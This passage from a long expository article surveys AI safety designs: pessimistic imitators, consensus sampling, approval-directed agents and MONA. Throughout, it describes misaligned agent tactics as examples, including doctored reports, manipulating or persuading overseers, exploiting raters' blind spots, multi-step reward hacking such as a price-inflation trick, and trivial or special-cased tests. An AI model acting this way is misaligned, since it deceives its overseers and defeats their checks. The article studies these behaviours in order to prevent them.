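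A reader of the forum post about Cohen and colleagues' paper suggested applying the penalty at several scales, for instance to a summary of the conversation as well as its tokens. "The teacher says nothing throughout" would probably be an unusual summary, even though each additional silence is easy to predict. The reader noted that someone would need to test whether summaries of bad behaviour have low probability.

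### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The repair Cohen and colleagues propose is a different kind of imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed it to act only when all the plausible models of the human agree that the human might act that way. It works as follows:

1. Rank the models of the human by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller value keeps more models.
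3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the human to choose the action.

Suppose the exchange has just closed for the first time, α is 0.05, and the imitator has three models of the trader:

| | Weight | Wait | Sell a little | Sell everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
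| Model B | 0.30 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model C | 0.10 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 61% | 35% | 4% |
| Lowest probability | | 40% | 20% | 0% |

All three models pass the test in step 2. The bottom row adds up to 60%, so the pessimistic imitator asks the trader for help the other 40% of the time. An agent tied to the Bayesian average could sell everything for a penalty of 3.2 nats, but the penalty would be infinite if the agent were tied to the pessimistic imitator.

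The imitator also learns from asking for help. If it asks twice in this situation and the trader waits both times, model C's weight falls to 4.2%, which is too low for the imitator to keep considering that model. The lowest probabilities the remaining models assign are then 50% for waiting and 30% for selling a little, and the chance of asking falls to 20%.

The guarantee requires the correct model to stay among those the imitator keeps. If its starting weight is w, the probability that it is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w. In the example, this is about 92% if model A is correct, but only 50% if model C is. As long as the correct model stays, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the human's. Every log ratio in the KL formula is then at least as large as it would be with the real human, so

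KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖human)

If the agent stays within a KL limit relative to the pessimistic imitator, it also stays within that limit relative to the human. The agent therefore can't take an action the human would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I would never do" with "don't do anything I *might* never do". The change removes the error introduced by the imitator, but a KL limit has problems even with a perfect model of the human. For example, it can allow a rare disaster to become much more common.

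### How often the imitator asks for help

An imitator that asked for help at every step would be perfectly safe and completely useless, so the bound on requests is an essential part of the result. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so requests must become rarer, but they don't have to stop. If the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and continue asking after that.

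The bound is extremely loose. It is about 1.2 million for the three models above if A is correct. A more realistic starting weight for the correct model might be one in a million. To have a 99% chance of keeping it, the designers would then set α to one in 100 million, and the bound for three actions would be about 7 × 10³¹.

The results of a simulation were more encouraging. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and gave the imitator 531,441 possible models of her choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average. The clients wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client became dissatisfied enough to leave. But the researchers included the correct model among the 531,441, and the clients'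 tastes never changed.

Requests also affect the safety of the whole system, because the human sometimes chooses an action that the imitator could have chosen itself. The combined probability of an action can therefore be up to 1 + θ times the human's own. In the trading example, if model A is correct, the combined chance of selling a little is 20% + 0.4 · 30% = 32%, slightly above the trader's 30%. These small increases compound over many steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that are sufficiently unlikely under the human stay unlikely. But for the three-model example over 1,000 steps, their bound is informative only if the event's probability under the human is below about 10⁻⁴⁶⁷⁶, so in practice it is useful only for things the human would essentially never do.

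### What the theory assumes

Solomonoff induction can't be run on any computer, because it considers every possible program. Cohen and colleagues defend it as an idealisation of very careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if such reasoning causes a problem, training imitators to reason more carefully may bring them closer to it. This argument is a reasonable cause for concern, but it doesn't show that existing language models give every simple behaviour the probability the theorem requires. A real imitator might confidently rule out some simple behaviour, or give it far more weight than an ideal imitator would.

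The pessimistic imitator must include a correct model of the human among its candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. They suggest that a close approximation might be good enough, but do not prove this. Designers must also estimate the correct model's starting weight, w, to choose α. Letting the human act alone at first can help, because models that disagree with the human quickly lose weight. The bound on requests grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w, so raising w from one in a million to one in ten, with α raised in proportion, would reduce the bound by a factor of about 10²⁰.

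No one knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a set of separately trained models might be a step towards one. Where a catastrophe is possible, though, they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the set covers every relevant possibility. If every model in the set gives a substantial probability to a teacher staying silent, taking the lowest of those probabilities won't exclude silence.

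### Attempts to make the repair practical

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, late 2025) gives a method that makes it easy to take the lowest probability across a fixed set of models. It assumes that at least s of the models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples an output from it, and computes that output's probability under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

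When s and R are both 1, this produces exactly the pessimistic imitator's choices for the set. For the three models of the trader, it waits 40% of the time, sells a little 20% of the time and abstains 40% of the time. With two rounds, it abstains only 16% of the time, but the guarantee is half as strong.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources of images. One source secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture, so picking a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no unsafe images. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four rounds. Because the test used only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were also the same image model, so they agreed perfectly.

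Separately trained language models agree much less. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between models, even harmless ones, can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. A pessimistic imitator with a 1% chance of asking for help at each token would finish fewer than 1% of 500-token answers without asking. The method is better suited to short, constrained outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

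Rescaling the lowest probabilities so that they add up to 1 would remove the abstentions, but it would also break the guarantee. In the trading example, it raises the chance of selling a little from 20% to 33%, which is above the 30% that model A gives it. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this rescaled minimum in a family of ways to combine language models. Another response is to remove models that seem to cause trouble. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can greatly weaken consensus sampling, and proposes excluding models that the algorithm identifies as unsafe. For an imitator, excluding models could be dangerous, because the one model that disagrees with the others may be the only one that is right about the human.

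*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead uses the agent's uncertainty about new situations to make it cautious. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of −L as possible, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to every future reward being −L, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so when L is 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover.

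A simple unprecedented event makes such a disaster plausible for the same reason that it gave the earlier agent an opening. The agent has to take seriously the short programs in which everything changes when the event occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes event E until a mentor has done so. They also prove that the expected number of these safety handovers is at most

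L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward, and w is the starting weight of the correct model of the environment. Protecting against an event that takes one more bit to describe requires doubling L, which also doubles this bound.

This agent can't be computed exactly either, and nobody has tested an approximation. It avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones, so it can't achieve a simple result that its mentors never achieve. The theorem also doesn't protect against harms that take a long program to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restriction, and that the mentor might then be unable to stop the successor.

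### Having a human available

All of these designs need either a person who can take over or a safe way to do nothing. Doing nothing is usually harmless for a system that writes text, but a trading agent that stops acting still owns its shares. If the exchange closes at three in the morning, the firm needs a trader who can respond before the position becomes dangerous.

The agent could also need a lot of help. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also hands control to its mentors at random times, to learn from them. Under the schedule in their theorem, with γ at 0.99, the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) also aims for an agent that asks for help less and less often, and judges it by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe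 at each step. This standard is demanding, since an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

The guarantees also depend on the human's own actions being safe. But an event that is new to the imitator may be new to the human too. For example, a trader who has never seen the exchange close may panic and sell everything.

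## Choosing the action a human would rate highest

People are often better at judging actions than at choosing them, so an agent could follow their considered judgement instead of copying their behaviour. For example, a trader who sells everything in a panic might recognise, after thinking it over, that this was a mistake.

### The procedure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, proposed such an agent in the 2010s. In *Approval directed agents* he calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Arthur chooses as follows:

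1. Consider each available action.
2. Estimate the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think about it.
3. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur may have to think about consequences to predict what Hugh would say, but the method doesn't involve scoring outcomes. The ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. One overseer can therefore serve many agents, and Arthur can imagine Hugh with assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. Christiano prefers a few hours of imagined reflection to centuries of it, because someone who thought for that long might come to care about different things, or become convinced that the world is a simulation.

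Suppose the trading agent has four plans. The ratings in the table are illustrative and come from the head of the trading desk.

| Plan | Expected profit | Rating today, on reflection | Rating the head would enter next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trades | $50,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bet on a crash, then cause it | $50 million | 0 | 0 |
| Trade on a harmless price discrepancy | $300,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
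| Ordinary trades and a doctored report that makes them look brilliant | $50,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An agent that maximises profit causes the crash. An approval-directed agent uses the ratings in the third column and trades on the discrepancy.

The way the overseer gives ratings can change which action the agent chooses. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh could instead make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. If turning back always gets 0.995, while driving gets 1 on a sound bridge and 0 on a failing one, Arthur turns back. But if the risk were one in 10,000, Hugh would have to rate turning back above 0.9999, and few people make such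 fine distinctions. Christiano's other rule avoids the need for them by having Hugh rate driving highly only if Arthur *knows* that the bridge is safe.

### What approval is meant to gain over a utility function

An agent with the wrong utility function has a reason to stop people from correcting it, because the correction would lower its score. An approval-directed agent has no such reason if the overseer would approve of the correction. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later post by Christiano, considers an agent that people have told to shut down, though it believes it could serve them better by staying on. The agent shuts down if the user would rate that action highest.

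Christiano also expects mistakes in the design to do less damage. He thinks that if Hugh were too apathetic to look closely at the actions he rated, Arthur would just do careless work, which people would soon notice. Christiano allows for exceptions, such as somebody else entering false ratings, or a system that models the wrong overseer. That overseer would have a motive to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, to avoid being replaced.

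Another advantage is that nobody needs a complete theory of value. Judging whether a utility function ranks whole futures correctly could require far more wisdom than anyone has, since a future might last billions of years and contain societies we can't imagine. To judge an action, the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. In Christiano's example, an agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the agent's evidence. For similar reasons, designers don't have to settle in advance how an agent should treat infinite values or tiny probabilities. If a provisional answer had repugnant consequences, the overseer would reject the actions that followed from it.

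An agent might still pursue goals internally, for instance by running whatever calculation best helps it predict Hugh's ratings. Christiano suggests making these inner steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. Not every step can be chosen this way, because checking whether Hugh would approve of moving a number between two registers itself requires moving numbers. At the lowest level the program follows its instructions, as a goal-directed program does.

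Having Hugh approve the agent's inner steps, if it worked, could make the agent safer than one that only maximises his approval of its final choice. Hugh might mistakenly give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and a maximiser would look for such actions. An agent built from approved steps would not, because Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes. Critics answer that the same problem remains, since Hugh can also misjudge a step. Each step may be easier to judge than the final action, but there are many more steps to judge.

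### Judging by the present overseer

An agent that tried to maximise the ratings it will *receive* would use the last column of the table and send the doctored report. It would get a rating of 0.98 next week for an action that would appal the head of the desk today.

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) calls this the hard problem of wireheading. Wireheading means gaining reward by taking control of its source. In the easy problem, the source is software, and an agent that maximises the software's future output gains by tampering with it. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent score every plan with its *current* utility function. A plan to rewrite the function so that everything scores 1 then gets a low score, because it achieves nothing the current function values.

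Approval-directed agents apply the same idea to a human. The agent estimates how the present head of the desk, whom nobody has yet misled, would rate the plan to send a doctored report. The rating is 0.02, so the agent doesn't send the report. Demski adds that such agents seek approval for each action and don't plan ahead to maximise total approval.

The protection depends on how the agent makes its prediction and when Hugh gives the rating. In one version of Christiano's design, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh may enter after the event. He predicts how Hugh will rate each action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This is safe from manipulation only if Arthur doesn't also consider how each action would change Hugh's ratings. If he does, the doctored report is worth 0.98 again.

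### Searching for the overseer's blind spots

Taking the action with the highest predicted rating is still strong optimisation, with a person's opinion as the target. Suppose the head of the desk would misjudge one in a million of the plans the agent could describe, giving top marks to a plan that looks like a sensible hedge but would crash the market. As with the search for profit, a weak agent will probably never find such a plan, but one that considers ten million plans almost certainly will, and will rank it above every honest plan with a lower rating.

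The apathetic overseer therefore seems more dangerous than Christiano suggests. If Hugh checks plans only superficially, a weak agent may do careless work, but a strong agent can find a harmful plan that looks perfect to him.

Christiano acknowledges a worse possibility in *Abstract approval-direction*. If people train the agent on real ratings, it may choose actions whose descriptions distort the judgement of the person viewing them, even if nothing the agent does in the world deceives that person. He reports that some researchers consider this reason enough to reject the approach.

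The danger depends on what the agent can choose between. An agent choosing among ten approved trades has little opportunity to exploit anybody's judgement. If it can choose any 100-word text, a vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives it 10³⁰⁰ options, and some will be extremely misleading. Having the overseer rate one small step at a time leaves less room for persuasion than having them rate a long sequence as a whole. Designers could also restrict the agent to plans to which a model of human behaviour assigns a reasonably high probability.

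Some critics think the design is wrong in principle, because the agent aims for high ratings rather than for what the ratings are meant to measure. A child who wants to be *thought* hard-working gains by fooling a parent, which wouldn't help a child who wants to work hard. These critics think designers should give the agent good values directly, so that it has no reason to look for mistakes in anyone's ratings.

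Defenders reply that instilling those values also depends on human judgement, which can be wrong. If people want an agent to care about making diamonds but once reward it for producing convincing pictures of diamonds, it may learn to care about pictures. Defenders add that an overseer doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit the remaining errors. Neither approach escapes human error, but an error that enters training by accident is still different from one that the agent has a reason to look for at every decision.

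### Whether a predictor of people would generalise safely

Christiano was optimistic that even a rough model of human approval would be safe. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. A model anywhere near correct would also predict that people want the agent to consult them and not manipulate them, so people could then correct the model's other mistakes.

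Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might summarise human behaviour with a general rule, such as "people approve of actions that maximise expected utility", and fill in its own version of utility. The rule could work in ordinary cases but predict in an extraordinary one that people would approve of something irreversible, perhaps their own deaths.

Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that a good predictor should be able to tell. People have discussed this kind of error in writing. If someone says that an action would be a catastrophic mistake, inferring that they wouldn't approve of it takes little insight, and certainly less than modelling them as an approximately rational agent. He also argued that utility maximisation describes ordinary human decisions badly, so the predictor would have plenty of evidence against the rule before any extraordinary case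 arose. When one did arise, the predictor wouldn't even need to be right, as long as it noticed that its hypotheses disagreed and asked someone.

Christiano's view has some mathematical support. When ratings lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion can change an action's expected rating by at most one billionth, so the agent will not choose an action that all the other hypotheses rate badly. By contrast, a careful imitator may give a harmful rule that same tiny weight, and an agent with a KL limit can still exploit it.

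This doesn't help if the predictor gives most of its weight to the wrong rule, which could happen if the right and wrong rules agree on all the training data. Yudkowsky worried that nobody would be able to settle the disagreement in time. A simple system might appear to have learned what people approve of only because its test cases resembled its training cases. His concern seems fair because the cases in dispute are by definition unlike the ones people can test.

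### The learned stand-in and the limits of understanding

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn roughly as a brain does, returned to the proposal in March 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme for building approval-directed agents. Byrnes doesn't believe it would produce very powerful agents. He still thinks approval-direction may be a good idea, but he describes two problems with it that Demski raised in 2018.

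A human overseer can't judge every plan the agent considers. The plans may be expressed only in terms of the agent's internal model, which people can't read, and Byrnes expects that the agent would have to evaluate billions or trillions of them. At a minute each, a trillion evaluations would take one person about 1.9 million years. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which may make mistakes the overseer wouldn't.

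Demski describes one way learning from labelled examples goes wrong. Suppose people label examples to teach a system what counts as building a bridge. The hypothesis "whatever these people labelled as bridge-building" fits the data at least as well as the intended concept, and no further labelled example can separate the two. A predictor of approval could similarly learn to predict the number somebody typed instead of the person's considered judgement. Demski suggests having people evaluate the system's hypotheses as well, for instance by classifying cases in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. This would require the system to explain its concepts in terms people understand.

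The other problem is that the agent can't act on ideas its overseer doesn't understand. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A model of its current supervisor can't rate this plan, because the supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means. Christiano accepted from the start that an approval-directed agent is limited by the lesser of its own ability and that of its overseer, Hugh. In chess, it would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

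Christiano proposes several ways to raise the limit. Hugh could judge how a chess program explores possible moves, not just which move it makes. If he thought carefully about each of a billion small decisions, the whole system could play much better than he does. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano adds that the agent can infer people's goals and use them to predict approval. Someone who needed an alien overseer's approval, for example, could observe what the aliens seem to want and help them get it. An agent seeking approval this way would stop if it predicted that the aliens would object, unlike an agent that simply pursues the inferred goals.

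Christiano relies most on bootstrapping, in which the overseer judges an agent with the help of another approval-directed agent. If a person and a weaker AI can together evaluate a slightly stronger AI, the stronger one can then help the person evaluate the next. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the AI for explaining new concepts until the simulated human understands them. The AI must have built each new concept out of older ones, so a person may be able to learn it in steps. If not, the reader argues, the idea might be nonsense that the overseer ought to reject. But the agent could also exploit a reward for seeming to be understood.

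### The argument from human pride

Byrnes argues that approval-direction is possible in a capable mind because people sometimes work that way. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could win it by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines how Hugh would react to it now and feels ashamed. The imagined Hugh judges the plan before Alex has deceived anyone, as the present overseer does in Demski's account.

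Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, a hypothetical innate signal in the brain. In his 2025 post *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he explains that a person first feels good when someone they like is pleased with them. The feeling then extends to when they only imagine what that person would think. As a result, people take pride in following social norms even when nobody is watching.

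A reader suggested that pride might be only a proxy for the advantages of long-term cooperation, since Hugh would become an enemy if he discovered the trick. An AI that was sure it would never be caught, or that had nothing to fear from an angry human, might then have no use for pride. Byrnes argues that some people keep to their standards even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for keeping to them. This is evidence against conscious calculation, but the habit could still have developed because it is usually beneficial.

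The same reader pointed out that people seek approval from whole groups, so many copies of an AI might come to value one another's approval above that of humans and drift away from human values together. Another reader objected that nothing corrects an imagined judge who is wrong. If Alex's idea of Hugh differs from what is good, Alex's pride will not reveal the difference.

These replies don't refute Byrnes's modest claim. He wants to know how a brain can do this at all, and a few people who sometimes do it are enough to answer that question. He acknowledges that other motives can outweigh pride, and he doesn't claim to know how to build an AI that has it.

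In a 2026 follow-up, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes is more doubtful. He considers an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also respects their norms. Norms can change, and the AI might gradually shift them until people accepted a life of nothing but artificial bliss, while doing only what people approved of at each stage. In the trading firm, if the agent could persuade the head of desk to raise the risk limit by 1% each week, the limit would be 2.8 times as high after two years. The present overseer would have approved each increase, but the agent would have influenced what that overseer was willing to approve.

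A rule against manipulation would help if anyone could define it. Byrnes reviews several attempts and finds none that separates manipulation from good advice:

- Designers could penalise the AI for any difference between what a person wants and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. This also discourages it from telling people relevant facts, since facts can change what they want.
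- They could treat influence as good if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it.
- They could require the AI to be indifferent to what people end up believing. Byrnes thinks such an AI would explain difficult ideas badly, because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands.

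The last difficulty directly affects bootstrapping, because the assistants that help an overseer understand a plan could also change the overseer's mind about it.

### How well human judgement withstands optimisation

Experiments and incidents with language models show that people's ratings have flaws that training can exploit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Reward models trained on human preferences sometimes scored such answers higher too.

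OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. More ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the fault, because they had helped cause it.

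Models can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to check each answer to a reading-comprehension question or programming problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models better at persuading the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests.

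Those models are now old, and the judges had minutes rather than the hours Christiano imagines. With longer to reflect, judges should catch some invented evidence. But nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, so the result is good evidence that optimising for ratings is enough to produce this kind of deception.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The experiment didn't test how people rate plans, and a person who gives to charity hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But an overseer who reads an AI's case for its own plan is in a similar position to the donors. If the AI can argue as convincingly for a bad plan as for a good one, the overseer's approval is weak evidence that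 the plan is good.

### What critique and debate add

An overseer could use a second AI to look for faults in the first one's work. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A critic is useful where a fault is easy to confirm once pointed out, as it often is in code. But the criticism that a trading plan will destabilise the market may be as hard for the overseer to check as the plan itself.

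In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each has a reason to expose the other's misleading claims, so their persuasive skills should partly cancel out. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. Judges who heard a debate were up to about ten percentage points more accurate than those who heard from a single AI adviser. That adviser may have been arguing for the wrong side, so the figure doesn't show how much debate adds to careful research by the judge.

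*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well bootstrapping would work as the gap in ability grows. The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit an overseer. They used the fitted results to calculate how often a weak system would successfully oversee a stronger one through a chain of intermediate systems. They set the gap between the weakest and strongest systems at 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player about 91% of the points. The calculated success rate was 52% in debate, 14% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10% in finding backdoors hidden in code, and 9% in a war game.

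These estimates are extrapolated from curves fitted to simple games with AI overseers, so the percentages may not apply to people judging real plans. The difference between the games is more informative. In debate, an opponent is effectively rewarded for finding the flaw, whereas the overseer in the backdoor game has to find it alone. Even so, the debate overseer would fail almost half the time at this gap, and an approval-directed agent that can generate many candidate plans needs only one failure it can predict.

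## Training on a human's forecast instead of the outcome

An approval-directed agent chooses actions by predicting a person's judgement. Developers can aim for a similar effect in training by rewarding each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be and ignoring any reward it brings later. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it on three tasks that give agents an incentive to cheat.

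### What each kind of training rewards

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximise its expected return, the total of its current and later rewards. If rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, the return from step t is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Each action therefore gets credit for everything it makes possible later. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval term, Aₜ, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

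rₜ + Aₜ

Later rewards don't affect how strongly training reinforces an action, so the optimisation is myopic. The overseer considers an action's likely future effects when deciding whether to approve it, which makes the approval non-myopic. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only steps that the overseer expects to help.

Suppose that on Monday the trading agent chooses whether the firm will value its holding of a thinly traded share by brokers' quotes or by the latest sale price. On Tuesday the agent trades, and its reward is the reported profit. If the firm uses the latest sale price, the agent can make the whole holding appear to have gained value by buying a few more shares at an inflated price. The head of the trading desk finds the latest sale price an odd choice but doesn't foresee this trick. The rewards in the table are illustrative, and γ is 1.

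| Monday's choice | Head's rating on Monday | Reward on Tuesday | Ordinary return | MONA's score for Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' quotes | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Latest sale | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent the trick, whereas MONA teaches it to use brokers' quotes. For MONA to work here, the head only has to rate the step that prepares for the cheating slightly lower than the honest one, and can do this without detecting any cheating. But if the head liked using the latest sale for its simplicity and rated it 0.9, MONA would teach the agent to choose it. Inflating the price on Tuesday would then bring an immediate reward, so the agent would learn to do that too.

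### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as sending a doctored report that impresses the person rating it. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In the valuation trick, for example, choosing to value shares at the latest sale price earns nothing by itself, and buying shares at an inflated price just loses money if the firm values them at brokers' quotes instead.

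MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step hacking. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah defend this as progress on the assumptions that people can evaluate one action more easily than a long sequence and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. A longer sequence gives the agent more ways to deceive the overseer, and its early steps can tamper with later evaluations or lead to situations nobody has seen before. In an interview with Filan (2025), Lindner said he expects multi-step hacking to be more severe and much harder to fix. These assumptions are reasonable if each step is small, but a single large step, such as an order to sell everything, could also crash a market.

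### The theorem on control incentives

An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could raise the agent's score. Farquhar and colleagues find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has a control incentive over anything on a path from its action to a reward that counts towards that action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's choice on Monday affects its situation and reward on Tuesday, and training credits Monday's choice with Tuesday's reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, training doesn't credit Monday's choice with Tuesday's reward. According to the theorem, the agent then has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer on Monday, but not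 by preparing to mislead anyone on Tuesday.

This is why approval must not depend on observed outcomes. If the head sees Tuesday's reported profit before rating Monday's choice, the diagram gains a path from the choice through the profit to the rating. This restores the incentive for the trick, even though the optimisation is still myopic.

The theorem describes what training encourages, which may differ from what a trained model does. A model could have learned long-term goals earlier, or could reason its way to an action that commits it to a plan in later steps. MONA wouldn't reward this behaviour, but might not prevent it.

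Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can outperform imitation. Suppose the approval equals the total reward an expert would collect after the agent's action. The agent then picks the best next action, assuming the expert will take over, and does at least as well as the expert overall. For example, if a human trader usually waits, but would end up with $60,000 after buying and $50,000 after waiting, the agent buys.

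If the approval equals the highest total reward anyone could collect afterwards, the agent becomes optimal for the written-down reward, which may be flawed. In the trading example, this approval would be 5 for the latest sale and 1 for brokers' quotes, so the agent would learn the trick. MONA is safer than ordinary training only if the overseer leaves the trick out of the forecast or counts it as bad.

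### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, turned a description of a programming problem into ten tests, then wrote code to pass them. This imitates a project where people rely on an AI to help define success. A second copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code earned a reward for the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

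Farquhar and colleagues used the same rating method for an agent trained with MONA and one trained normally. Training differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the tests. Test quality had a tenth of the weight of passing the tests. If easier tests lowered the quality rating from 1 to 0.7 but raised the pass rate from 70% to 100%, the ordinary agent would lose 0.03 and gain 0.3. Under MONA, only the loss would affect how the agent learned to write tests.

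After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's code sorted it. Over ten training runs each, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on tests that neither had written.

The result is good evidence that rating each step is not enough if later rewards still reinforce earlier steps. But it doesn't fully explain why the MONA agent wrote better tests. Filan pointed out that a trivial test is still correct, so it should get full marks. Lindner answered that MONA gives the agent no incentive to shift towards trivial tests, and that the rating model probably rated more thorough ones slightly higher. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone.

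Lindner argued that human raters would have a similar preference, because someone who can't identify a hack may still find the preparation for it strange. This is plausible for ten identical tests. The case is harder if an agent can make its preparations look as sensible as honest work, because its behaviour might then depend on which strategy it happened to try first.

The researchers also prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. The prompt may have affected which strategies the model explored. The agents sometimes cheated in a single step, by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this kind of cheating, but MONA itself doesn't prevent it.

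### Loan decisions with a monitor

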